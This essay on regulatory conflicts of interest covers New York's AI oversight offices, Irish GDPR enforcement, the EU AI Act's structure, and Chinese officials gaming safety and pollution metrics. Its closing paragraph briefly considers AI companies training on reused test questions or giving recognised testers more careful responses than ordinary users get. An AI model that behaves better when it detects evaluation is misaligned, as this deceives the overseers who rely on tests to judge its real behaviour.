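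This arrangement separates some of the conflicting rewards. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Hochul courts the industry and has launched a $55 million AI research centre at a state university. If DIGIT went easy on a developer, James, whom voters elect separately, could still sue. But she would need to know about the problem, and incident reports go to DIGIT first, so her ability to act will depend largely on whether DIGIT shares them promptly with her office.

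Both offices are starting almost from nothing. DIGIT announced its first full-time employee only in September, and James was still hiring in November. Compulsory fees on large developers will fund the oversight, so the office should depend less on the state budget. If New York brings no cases in early 2027, a shortage of experienced staff is a more likely reason than a wish to please OpenAI.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

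A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what can happen when a local agency has to apply rules to a company the city is eager to have, though the issue was air pollution rather than AI safety. In 2024, xAI chose Memphis for Colossus, one of the world's largest AI data centres, and local business leaders celebrated the investment. The grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines.

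In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. None had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues these permits, considered portable turbines outside its authority if they stayed in one place for less than a year. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, over the objections of many residents.

The county may have wanted to protect the investment, but it argued that the rule did not apply, and officials elsewhere might have read the rule the same way. The nonprofit's lawyers argued that federal law contained no such exemption, and *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that the US Environmental Protection Agency had ruled out the exemption for turbines of this kind. Showing that growth was the motive would require finding a less valuable company that had used similar turbines in the county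 and been treated differently.

Most of the pollution landed near the site, in a part of south-west Memphis where residents are mostly Black and already lived with heavy industry, but the whole city and county share the taxes. So even when a harm stays inside the enforcer's territory, it can fall mainly on people with little influence over the enforcer.

### Voters who do not want the investment

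On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

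These places are not typical, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, such a lopsided result weakens the assumption that growth always wins votes for local officials, and it should worry any mayor who was counting on a new project to do so.

Voters who oppose data centres may not reward strict oversight of AI models. A data centre uses local water and land and may employ few people once it is built, whereas an AI laboratory brings well-paid staff and hardly disturbs its neighbours. A governor could therefore please the same voters by opposing the data centre and courting the laboratory.

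## Do EU member states go easy on the technology firms they host?

Any US state attorney general can sue OpenAI, wherever the company is based. European data protection law instead puts one regulator in charge, in the country where a company has its main EU base. For Google, Meta, TikTok and many other foreign technology firms, that country is Ireland, whose government depends heavily on the taxes such firms pay.

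Ireland's regulator has been slow, and other countries' regulators have pushed it to be stricter. But it has been about as slow with Irish public bodies, which bring in no investment, so a desire to protect large employers cannot fully explain the delays. The EU's later laws on platforms and AI rely less on the host country for enforcement.

### One complaint about Facebook

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 25 May 2018. That day, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of an Austrian Facebook user. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent or the need to fulfil a contract. Facebook, now Meta, had written personalised advertising into its terms of service and argued that showing the adverts was part of its contract with users. According to noyb,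 this was a way to avoid asking for consent.

The Austrian regulator could not decide the case itself. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the regulator in the country where a firm has its main EU base leads any cross-border case, so that companies don't have to deal with every national regulator separately. Meta's base is in Dublin, so the complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

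In October 2021 the DPC sent its counterparts a draft decision. The DPC accepted that Meta could in principle rely on the contract, but found that the company had explained itself badly to users and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the other regulators can comment on such a draft, and the lead regulator must take due account of their views. If one of them makes a "relevant and reasoned objection", the lead regulator must either amend the draft or refer the dispute for a binding decision to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit.

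Ten regulators objected to parts of the Irish draft decision on Facebook or to a similar one on Instagram. In December 2022 the Board decided that Meta could not rely on the contract and that the fines had to be higher. More than four and a half years after the user complained, the DPC fined the company €210 million over Facebook, almost six times the top of the range it had first proposed, and €180 million over Instagram.

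The Board also told the DPC to investigate how Meta used especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC went to court instead, arguing that the Board had no power to order new investigations. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in January 2025 and made the DPC pay the costs. A regulator keen to investigate Meta could have opened the case, though regulators may also resist orders from their peers on principle, whatever they think of the company.

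Most disagreements end long before that stage. In a case that the DPC closed in 2025, Microsoft had deleted a user's stored files without making clear that it had terminated the account. One foreign regulator objected to the Irish draft, the DPC revised it, and all the regulators accepted the new version.

The Board can thus correct a lenient draft, but other regulators cannot object until there is a draft. They do have an emergency power. Norway used it in 2023 to ban Meta's personalised advertising on its territory for three months, and the Board then extended the ban across Europe. But a regulator has to show urgency to use this power, which is difficult when the problem is that an ordinary investigation has run into its fifth year.

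### What Ireland stands to lose

Two companies, widely understood to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, or roughly €11 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology firms operate in Ireland, and more than 100,000 people work in the sector there.

Ireland has little more than 1% of the EU's population, so when a company misuses the data of users across the EU, about 99% of those affected live in other countries. Ireland's share of the harm is far below the tenth that would have made enforcement worthwhile for the city in the earlier example.

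The one-stop shop also lets companies choose their regulator, because a firm that moves its main EU base to another member state comes under that state's regulator. A country could in principle attract companies with lenient enforcement. That does not mean Ireland did, since low taxes had brought many technology firms to Dublin years before the GDPR applied.

All three conditions point towards leniency, which makes Ireland a good place to look for it.

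### Slow with Google, and with everyone else

In 2018 consumer organisations complained that Google tracked people's locations without a proper legal basis. The DPC opened an inquiry in February 2020 and announced its decision on 21 September 2026. Data Protection Commission (2026) found that Google had processed location data unlawfully, been unclear with users and kept the data too long. The DPC fined Google €403 million, though its inquiry covered conduct only up to February 2020.

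Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, calls Ireland a bottleneck and reports almost a decade of complaints that the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) drags out cases, sides with large companies and makes secret arrangements with them. The head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, which was behind the complaint against Google, welcomed the decision but said that acting late could do as much damage as not acting.

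An agency that shields important employers should be noticeably quicker with everybody else. The DPC's own records allow a rough comparison:

| Case | Start | Final decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, location data | Inquiry opened February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| TikTok, transfers of data to China | Inquiry opened September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
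| City of Dublin Education and Training Board, malware on a server | Breach reported November 2018 | June 2025 | 6 years 7 months |
| University of Limerick, hacked email accounts | Last breach reported January 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years 11 months |
| Health service, ransomware in a hospital laboratory | Inquiry opened October 2019 | Only a draft by December 2025 | Over 6 years |

The Dublin education board, which awards student grants, pays no corporate tax and cannot move to another member state, yet its case took as long as Google's. The DPC had finished its inquiry reports on the hospital laboratory by March 2021, but then took more than four years to produce a draft decision. These delays look more like the result of a staff shortage or a cumbersome procedure than of favouritism.

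Five cases are too few to settle the question, and the starting points in the table differ slightly. Equal delay may also be the wrong standard, because the DPC says it puts its resources where they benefit the most people. The malware in Dublin affected about 13,000 people and Google's tracking affected hundreds of millions, so by that principle the DPC should have dealt with Google first.

The DPC's handling of individual complaints raises a different doubt. In 2025 it received 315 valid cross-border complaints and concluded 208, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Of the concluded complaints, 163 ended in an amicable settlement and only six in a decision. A settlement can give the complainant a quick and useful result, such as a copy of their data, and it counts as a concluded case. But it produces no finding that the company broke the law,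 so the company has less reason to treat its other users differently. Because of the multitask problem, an agency under pressure to clear its backlog would probably settle many complaints, whether or not anyone there wanted to go easy on the companies.

### Fines that companies have not paid

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent of the total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

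The gap comes mostly from Irish law and the courts. A fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and a company can appeal first. This is fairly quick when nobody objects: the DPC fined the Dublin education board €125,000 in June 2025, and a court confirmed the fine that December. Large companies do object, and The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google was challenging its €403 million fine within seven weeks.

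LinkedIn's appeal shows how long this can take. The DPC fined the company €310 million in October 2024 for using personal data for targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. LinkedIn appealed within a month. In June 2025 the High Court agreed to settle four preliminary questions first, including how closely a court should review the DPC's decisions and whether a company may bring new evidence. It heard arguments on them in December. In October 2026, two years after the fine, the questions were still unsettled. Both sides had appealed, and the Supreme Court had agreed to take the case directly (Colliander (2026), in *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans*).

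The courts can also suspend the orders that come with a fine. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and told it to stop sending European users' data to China unless it complied with the law within six months. TikTok argued that obeying would cost billions of dollars and force it to move thousands of staff. The DPC opposed a suspension over four days of hearings, lost in November 2025, and took the matter to the Supreme Court. After a further High Court ruling in June 2026, the DPC was reconsidering the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

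This suggests a regulator whose powers are weak against a company with good lawyers, rather than an unwilling one. The European Commission is in a stronger position in competition cases, where a company that appeals a fine must still pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Ireland's parliament could presumably move closer to that model, and its failure to do so may be better evidence of the government's priorities than the DPC's record is.

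Ireland accounted for €531 million of the €1.15 billion in fines that national regulators across the EU imposed in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. The DPC's defenders can point to Ireland's large share, but nearly all of it came from the TikTok fine. The DPC's three other final decisions in large inquiries that year concerned Irish public bodies, which it fined a total of €773,000.

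Much of Ireland's total since 2018 is also due to other countries. The DPC's draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States would have ordered the company to stop them without fining it. The Board insisted on a fine, and the resulting €1.2 billion penalty in 2023 is the largest of all. Including the fines over Facebook and Instagram, cases in which the Board overruled a milder Irish draft account for about €1.6 billion, more than a third of all the fines Ireland has imposed.

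The more recent record looks better. The other regulators agreed to the TikTok decision, and the Board did not need to make it stricter. The DPC may have become tougher, or it may have learned what its counterparts will accept and now write its drafts accordingly, but the result for users is much the same.

### Can an independent regulator be rewarded for growth?

EU law requires data protection regulators to be independent, so an Irish minister cannot tell Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to go easy on Apple. DPC staff also don't win promotion by attracting data centres to Ireland. If the reward for growth influences the DPC's decisions, it must do so indirectly.

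The Irish government could influence the Data Protection Commission (DPC) through its budget, which the government proposes. The DPC received €29.1 million in 2025, about €1 million more than the year before, while new cases rose by 45%. The government had set the budget before anybody could know about the surge, which the DPC attributes partly to people using AI to write complaints, so the gap is weak evidence of neglect. The DPC had also grown to 295 staff, too many for a token regulator. A better test would be whether the government restricts its funding after a year of large fines, or raises it to match a workload that stays high.

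The DPC's fines go to the Irish treasury, not to its own budget. Even if companies paid every fine since 2018, the total would be well under half of what two of them pay in corporate tax in a single year. A finance minister who thought strict enforcement might drive either of those two away would not want to risk that for the fines.

The government also appoints the commissioners. In October 2025 it added a third, Niamh Sweeney, over the objections of privacy groups. She had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, so she knows how the companies work but may also be more receptive to their arguments than an outsider would be. Sweeney was one of the three commissioners who made the Google decision, which is some evidence against general leniency towards the industry, though a case against Meta, her former employer, would be a harder test.

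The clearest signs of national politics are in how the rules are written, more than in how they are enforced. Ireland has held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU since July 2026, so it chairs the negotiations between member states on digital laws. More than 50 academics asked it to step aside from digital and tax matters. In September noyb published a leaked Irish draft that would let companies train AI on personal data without consent. Other member states had removed such a clause from the main text in June, and critics said the Irish version went further than the European Commission's proposal. In November the Irish prime minister also opposed an EU levy on digital services, according to The Irish Times' *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland* (2026).

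But The Brussels Times reports that Germany and other large countries also informally supported the idea behind the draft on AI training. Barry Colfer, a researcher at a Dublin institute for European affairs, says that Ireland's position reflects ordinary divisions within the EU. A country might want the looser rules in the draft because it hosts American firms, because it hopes to build firms of its own, or because it thinks the existing rules are bad.

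This resembles what happened in the American states, where governors tried to soften AI laws while separately elected attorneys general enforced the laws they had. A government that wants to please companies has little direct control over individual cases when the regulator is legally independent, so changing the law is more likely to work.

### Taking the largest platforms away from their hosts

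The EU avoided giving Ireland the same role again in its next large digital law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms. Smaller platforms still answer to the country where they are established. But for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the European Commission alone enforces the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the national regulator, which must leave a case to the Commission once the Commission opens proceedings.

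National regulators therefore still have some responsibility for the largest firms. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, and Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that Musk and the company failed in court to stop the investigation. At least one Irish agency is thus pursuing a large firm that Ireland hosts, and the firm is resisting in much the same way as LinkedIn and TikTok. The Commission has not been especially fast either. It opened its own proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine under the Act, of €120 million.

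For data protection, the EU kept the one-stop shop and tried to speed it up. Legislators adopted a regulation in November 2025, applying from April 2027, under which a cross-border investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The Google investigation took 79 months. The deadlines address the delays that the Board could not correct, because other regulators will now know when a draft decision is late. But they do not shorten the court cases that follow, and a regulator with the same staff and less time may settle more cases or investigate them less thoroughly.

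### The AI Act has no lead country

The AI Act regulates AI systems more like toasters than like social networks. Market surveillance authorities enforce toaster safety by checking products on sale in their own country, wherever the manufacturer is based. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how countries set up their AI regulators, explains that the Act makes these authorities responsible for AI systems on the market or in use in their territory. They can ask for documents, test systems and impose fines. A Danish authority that finds a dangerous hiring tool from a Dublin company can act without waiting for Irish regulators.

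If the Danish authority restricts the tool, it informs the Commission and the other countries. They normally have three months to object. If one does, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

| | GDPR | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the largest firms? | The regulator of the main EU base | Mainly the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model; national authorities for other systems |
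| Who can act if the host country does not? | Others can object to its drafts, or take urgent temporary measures | The Commission | Any country where the system is on the market |
| Can a firm change its regulator by moving its base? | Yes | Only if it is a smaller platform | Hardly |

A lenient host state can therefore offer less to an AI company than to a company that collects personal data. The AI company would still face the authorities of the 26 other member states, once all of those states have set them up.

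The notifying authorities are a possible exception. They approve and monitor the private organisations that certify certain high-risk systems before sale. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them, so a manufacturer can look for a lenient certifier anywhere in the EU. Lithuania's notifying authority is its Innovation Agency, whose name suggests it may have other priorities. There is no evidence that the agency has been lenient, and the main duties for these systems do not yet apply.

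### Who is late, and why?

A week before the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found 13 countries that had announced none. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27, as Marcelin reports. The June 2026 count by the Future of Life Institute, still the most recent full one, breaks down like this:

| Authorities | Countries |
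|---|---|
| Both required kinds named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly named, or only proposed | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

France, Germany and Sweden usually attract much of the EU's private AI investment, yet they are in the middle group rather than last, where they would be if governments delayed to protect that investment. Ireland, which hosts the most American firms, had finished naming authorities, while Croatia and Bulgaria, which have far less to protect, had named none.

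Administrative capacity does not explain the list very well either, at least if capacity means money and staff. Malta and Cyprus were ready despite having some of the smallest administrations in the EU, while Austria and Belgium were not ready despite being rich.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to more ordinary causes. Ministries and agencies argue over who gets the new powers, parliaments are slow, and elections interrupt the process. In France, the division of work among agencies was in dispute for months. Germany held an early election in 2025, and its cabinet adopted a draft law only in February 2026. Luxembourg's government introduced a draft in December 2024 that had still not become law eighteen months later. Cyprus avoided much of this by giving every role to its Commissioner of Communications.

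The countries that were late in 2025 also had less reason to hurry after November, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Their delay still mattered, because the Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, since August 2026. An employer in Vienna that used emotion recognition on its staff in June 2026 was breaking EU law, but Austria had not named the authority responsible for stopping it. Other countries' authorities could not easily step in, because the system was used only in Austria.

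Naming an authority is a low standard. Denmark's law gave that role to its Agency for Digital Government from August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute counts the country as complete. Yet a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still lacked a national supervisor and a way for people to complain. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the newspaper meant the duties that had just begun to apply. Spain, by contrast, set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before any other member state, but counts as only partly ready because its notifying authority is still a proposal.

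### Fifteen regulators in Ireland

Ireland has divided AI enforcement among 15 existing bodies, each checking AI in the field it already knows. The planned National AI Office is to coordinate them. For now, the enterprise minister acts as contact point in its place and is also one of four notifying authorities.

This arrangement helps counter the growth reward, because a company that wanted lenient treatment for a product used in banks, hospitals and schools would have to persuade several regulators, most of which have no role in attracting investment. The new coordinating office matters more, because if it answers to the enterprise minister and decides which of the 15 regulators takes a difficult case, the department that wants AI companies in Ireland will have some influence over who checks them.

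Limited capacity is the more obvious weakness. Fifteen bodies each need staff who understand AI, or a team they can share, and a small regulator may have only one case a year to learn from. A record of lax enforcement in Ireland in 2028 could therefore be due to inexperience rather than favouritism.

### What the AI Office took over in 2026

National authorities will supervise fewer of the large American developers' systems than legislators originally planned, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment to the AI Act, gave the AI Office supervision of most systems built on a company's own model. According to Marcelin, the Commission's proposal had also included AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. In August the AI Office also gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models.

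Some examples make the division clearer:

| Product | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that made the model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on the same model | National authorities |
| Credit-scoring software without a general-purpose model | National authorities |
| AI in a medical device | National authorities |

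OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have their EU bases in Ireland, according to the academics' letter in Népszava's *Kemény hangú levelet írtak tudósok az ír EU-elnökségnek* (2026). The Commission's AI Office will now supervise most of what they build on their own models, which removes much of Ireland's conflict of interest. However, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

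Ireland keeps one important power over the same companies. Training a model on personal data falls under the GDPR, so the DPC is still in charge under the one-stop shop. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year. The leaked Irish draft would weaken the rules that such inquiries enforce. Weakening these rules is how a country seeking AI investment could most help the companies it hosts.

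The high-risk duties that the amendment postponed would have given national authorities most of their work. They require providers to manage risks, check their training data and make human oversight possible. The duties were postponed to December 2027 for systems in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as toys. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties for the eight areas are otherwise unchanged.

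Legislators said the changes would simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, replies that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Either way, the EU's central legislators put off the duties, partly for the sake of growth, and the delay did not depend on any member state neglecting a rule.

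Once the duties apply, the conflict of interest may be strongest outside Ireland. National authorities will supervise the car suppliers, banks and medical equipment makers that use AI in their products, and in some regions these are the largest employers. A German authority has more reason to be lenient with a German manufacturer than with an American chatbot that it no longer supervises. Such leniency can be tested for fairly directly, because every country can check the products on its own market. If authorities abroad keep finding faults in a product that its home authority has passed, and the home authority readily finds such faults in imports, lack of skill will not explain the difference.

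## Does it help to score officials on safety as well?

If officials neglect safety because their superiors reward growth, the simplest remedy is to reward safety too. Provinces and cities would still enforce the rules, but the central government would add accident deaths, pollution readings or AI test results to their leaders' evaluations. China has tried this with workplace accidents and with river and air pollution. Officials responded, but some improved the figures without improving safety, and how much they could do this depended on who controlled the measurements.

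### Death ceilings

In 2004 China began giving each province a "death ceiling", a yearly limit on workplace deaths. Leaders whose province exceeded it could lose their chance of promotion. Fisman and Wang, whose earlier work found more deaths at politically connected companies, checked how closely reported deaths followed the ceilings. Fisman explains the results in an American Economic Association interview, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017).

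Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or roughly 8% a year, which was about what the provinces needed to meet their ceilings. Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio above one meant the province had exceeded it. The ratios clustered at or just below one. In Fisman's example, a province with a ceiling of 1,300 would report 1,300 deaths but not 1,301.

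Nobody can control accidents precisely enough to keep landing on a ceiling of 1,300 deaths. Even if the danger in a province stays the same, a total of about 1,300 independent deaths typically varies by about 36 from year to year (the square root of 1,300), and by more if single accidents kill several people. A province that averaged 1,300 deaths would therefore exceed the ceiling in about half of all years. A cautious province might aim for 1,200, and its results would scatter around that number. The figures also showed no sharp break at the ceiling as late as the third quarter, so provinces made the adjustment at the end of the year, when they knew how close they were.

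Fisman claims only that officials found some way to adjust the numbers, not that deaths went unreported. He compares this to reports that police in Chicago, under pressure to reduce homicides, reclassified some as natural deaths. Some of the bunching could even have occurred without false reporting. A province with 1,290 deaths in early December could close its most dangerous mines until January to stay below the ceiling, though the miners would be no safer the following year.

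Bunching is also consistent with real improvements in safety, because it shows that provinces adjusted their figures but not by how much. Suppose two provinces each have 1,450 deaths, and the ceiling for each falls to 1,300. One cuts its true deaths to 1,330 and reclassifies 30, while the other saves nobody and reclassifies 150, so both report 1,300. False reports probably do not explain the whole decline, since provinces would have had to disguise almost half of all workplace deaths by 2012, and the workers' relatives and colleagues would have known how they died.

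China continued to evaluate officials on safety after those years. Fujian province's work safety rules, for example, combine inspections and assessments of leaders with rewards and discipline.

### A few kilometres of river

Officials scored on water quality enforced the rules more strictly, but mostly where it affected their score. A monitoring station on a river detects only pollution from upstream. If promotion depends on its readings, an official gains by restraining a factory just upstream of the station, but not one just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared such factories around 161 national stations, using data from 2000 to 2007.

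They used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump at the station. Wages, roads and customers change little over a few kilometres, so firms on either side should be similar unless officials treat them differently. The government chose the sites mainly for hydrological reasons, before the readings affected officials' careers. Until 2002, polluting firms on both sides were about equally productive. In 2003 the environment ministry set targets for every station, water quality began to count towards promotion, and a productivity gap opened between polluting firms on the two sides.

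Firms just upstream came to discharge 52–57% less chemical oxygen demand than firms just downstream. They installed more treatment equipment, used less water and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. Treatment equipment costs money but produces nothing to sell, so it lowers a firm's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity was at least 24% lower upstream, a gap equal to about two years of growth for Chinese manufacturers at the time. Firms in non-polluting industries showed no such gap.

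Upstream firms also paid higher discharge fees, although they polluted less. These neighbours were in the same jurisdiction and under the same law, so neither a staff shortage nor a weak rule explains the difference. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) cites an internal document from December 2017 in which a city government ordered a list of polluters to shut down temporarily, for a period that depended on the readings at three stations.

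The gap varied with the leader's prospects and the type of station:

| Polluting firms | Productivity just upstream, compared with just downstream |
|---|---|
| All | About 30% lower (24% in a stricter comparison) |
| City leader young enough for promotion | About 43% lower |
| City leader close to or past the age limit | About 12% lower, which could be chance |
| Station with manual tests | About 26% lower |
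| Station with automatic tests | About 69% lower |

The result for leaders also held when He and colleagues followed individual leaders from age 56 to 57, when the chance of promotion largely disappears. The result for automatic stations is less certain, because it comes from only 932 observations and has a wide margin of error. But it fits the simple explanation that officials who can alter a reading have less need to clean the water.

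Rivers probably did become cleaner. Average water quality at the stations improved by more than half a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. But officials had the most reason to improve those readings, so they may overstate the change elsewhere. Industrial discharges of chemical oxygen demand fell by 27.6% nationwide between 2000 and 2007, which is better evidence because the few firms close to a station could not have achieved that alone.

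Targets also moved some pollution. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that uneven strictness along a river pushed polluting industry upstream, where its discharges did more harm to people downstream.

He and colleagues extend their estimates to the whole country and put the cost at between 800 billion and 1.5 trillion yuan in lost industrial output from 2001 to 2007. The range is wide because it depends on how they compare the firms, and it assumes that firms far from any station paid about as much to cut pollution as those nearby. They do not conclude that the rules were too strict, because little evidence shows how much people in China would pay for cleaner rivers. But a score can evidently make officials very strict with a few firms and leave others nearby alone, which costs more than spreading the same clean-up across all of them.

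### Air readings that officials could not edit

Air pollution provides the most direct evidence of what happens when officials lose control of the figures. China automated its air monitors on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings shortly before and after automation in 654 tests. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

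If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had included only about 74% of the pollution in the air. The air almost certainly did not become dirtier in one city after another on the day monitoring was automated. But new instruments may measure somewhat differently from old ones, so tampering may not explain the whole 35% increase. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that people had protected themselves too little because they believed the old figures.

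Automated monitoring corrects the pollution figures, but someone still has to reduce the pollution. *China's War on Pollution*, by Greenstone, He and colleagues, describes pollution targets for officials and real-time monitoring as parts of the same campaign, so it is hard to credit later improvements to either one alone. The river study suggests that the two work better together.

Scoring officials on safety therefore tends to improve what the score measures, where it is measured, as long as the officials do not control the measurement. If they do, even the people deciding promotions may learn little from the scores, as *The Limits of Meritocracy* found for mayors' reports on the one-child policy.

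### What Chinese cities count now

Nobody appears to have published a study of officials scored on AI safety enforcement, so any application to AI is inference. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), Chongqing's AI plan, aims for a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030 and for over 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents. Its opening goals also include a "basically sound" system of safety governance, with no number attached. A superior could easily tell whether Chongqing had missed the two numerical targets, but would find it hard to prove that the city had missed the safety goal.

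Some safety figures already serve as measures of growth. In a January 2026 review of local governments' achievements, the news site Huanqiu listed Beijing's first place in filed AI models next to the growth of its digital economy. Trying to stay first gives a city a reason to help companies file models, but no reason to block weak ones.

National guidance does not clearly put safety ahead of growth either. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, calls for equal weight on development and safety but names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. The multitask model predicts that even a well-designed safety score would change little if it carried few points compared with investment and output.

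Cybersecurity is a precedent for adding a digital risk to evaluations. Xihua University's 2022 rules, which implement a Party directive, make the results of cybersecurity checks an important part of its leaders' overall evaluation. But a university mostly has to protect its own networks, while a province would have to supervise other people's products.

### Scoring incidents

If the central government gives a province a higher score for reporting fewer AI incidents, officials can improve their score by making AI safer, but it is easier to discourage companies and hospitals from reporting. If the government instead rewards the province for every incident it finds, officials will want people to report, but will earn fewer points if they prevent incidents.

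In a hypothetical province, 100 incidents happen each year and half of them reach the official record. The central government learns of one in five of the other 50 through other sources, such as users or researchers.

| What the province does | Incidents | On the provincial record | Missing from the record, but discovered by the central government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 100 | 50 | 10 |
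| Discourages reporting | 100 | 20 | 16 |
| Encourages reporting | 100 | 80 | 4 |
| Prevents 30 incidents | 70 | 35 | 7 |

If a province scores higher for recording fewer incidents, it does best by discouraging reports, which lowers the recorded number to 20. Preventing incidents would lower it only to 35. If a province scores higher for recording more incidents, it does best by encouraging reports, but it has no reason to prevent incidents, because preventing 30 of them would lower its score by 15 points.

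The last column is a better basis for a score. If a province loses points only for incidents that the central government discovers and the province failed to record, it gains both by encouraging reports and by preventing harm. This works only if outsiders discover enough of the unrecorded incidents. If they found one in fifty instead of one in five, even the province that discourages reporting would have fewer than two such discoveries a year. It might accept that risk, or put pressure on the people most likely to talk. Officials could also protect their score by recording every trivial complaint in a line or two, unless the rules required enough detail for somebody to investigate.

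Officials could also misclassify incidents. In August 2026, Yicai reported that an industry standard due to take effect on 1 November sorts AI risks into four levels. A small financial loss counts as low, while a leak of critical data or the shutdown of essential business counts as severe. If the central government used similar levels for incidents and scored officials only on the severe ones, a company and a friendly official could agree to say that leaked data weren't critical. This would be easier than reclassifying a death, because people can disagree about how critical the data were.

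Regulators already publish counts of violations found. In July 2026 the national internet regulator announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals measure enforcement activity, but a province scored on its contribution to them could do well by deleting many minor items while leaving one dangerous industrial system alone.

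### Scoring audits and tests

The number of completed audits is easy to check but also easy to inflate. A province could inflate it by choosing simple systems, splitting one project into several, or hiring auditors who rarely object. The new industry standard calls for model audits that independently verify how a system runs and what it produces. That would make superficial audits harder, but an auditor who depends on the province for the next contract may not be very independent. A central inspector could repeat a few audits from each province and deduct points for faults the first auditor should have found.

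Scoring the share of systems tested seems fairer to small provinces, but officials can raise that share by counting fewer systems. If a province knows of 100 AI systems and tests 90, it scores 90%. If its inspectors then find 40 unregistered systems, the score drops to 64% until they test those too, so the province looks worse for being more diligent. A national register would help, as long as the province did not decide which systems belonged on it.

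The province would also need to agree with the central government on what counts as a test. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, could serve as a common measure for chatbots. It would be less useful for software that controls a chemical plant, so a province scored by that standard alone would have a reason to test chatbots first.

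### Blind tests by the central government

The central government could also test AI systems itself and score provinces on the results. It would pick systems at random in each province and use them as an ordinary customer would, without telling companies or local officials which ones it had chosen. Of the four measures, this comes closest to an automatic air monitor, because unless local officials found out about the tests, they could improve the results only by getting companies to fix their systems.

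Companies might well find out how they are being tested. If testers reuse the same questions, companies have a reason to train their models on the answers. A company might also recognise the testers' accounts and give them more careful responses than other customers get. Using new questions and ordinary accounts would reduce both problems, at some expense.

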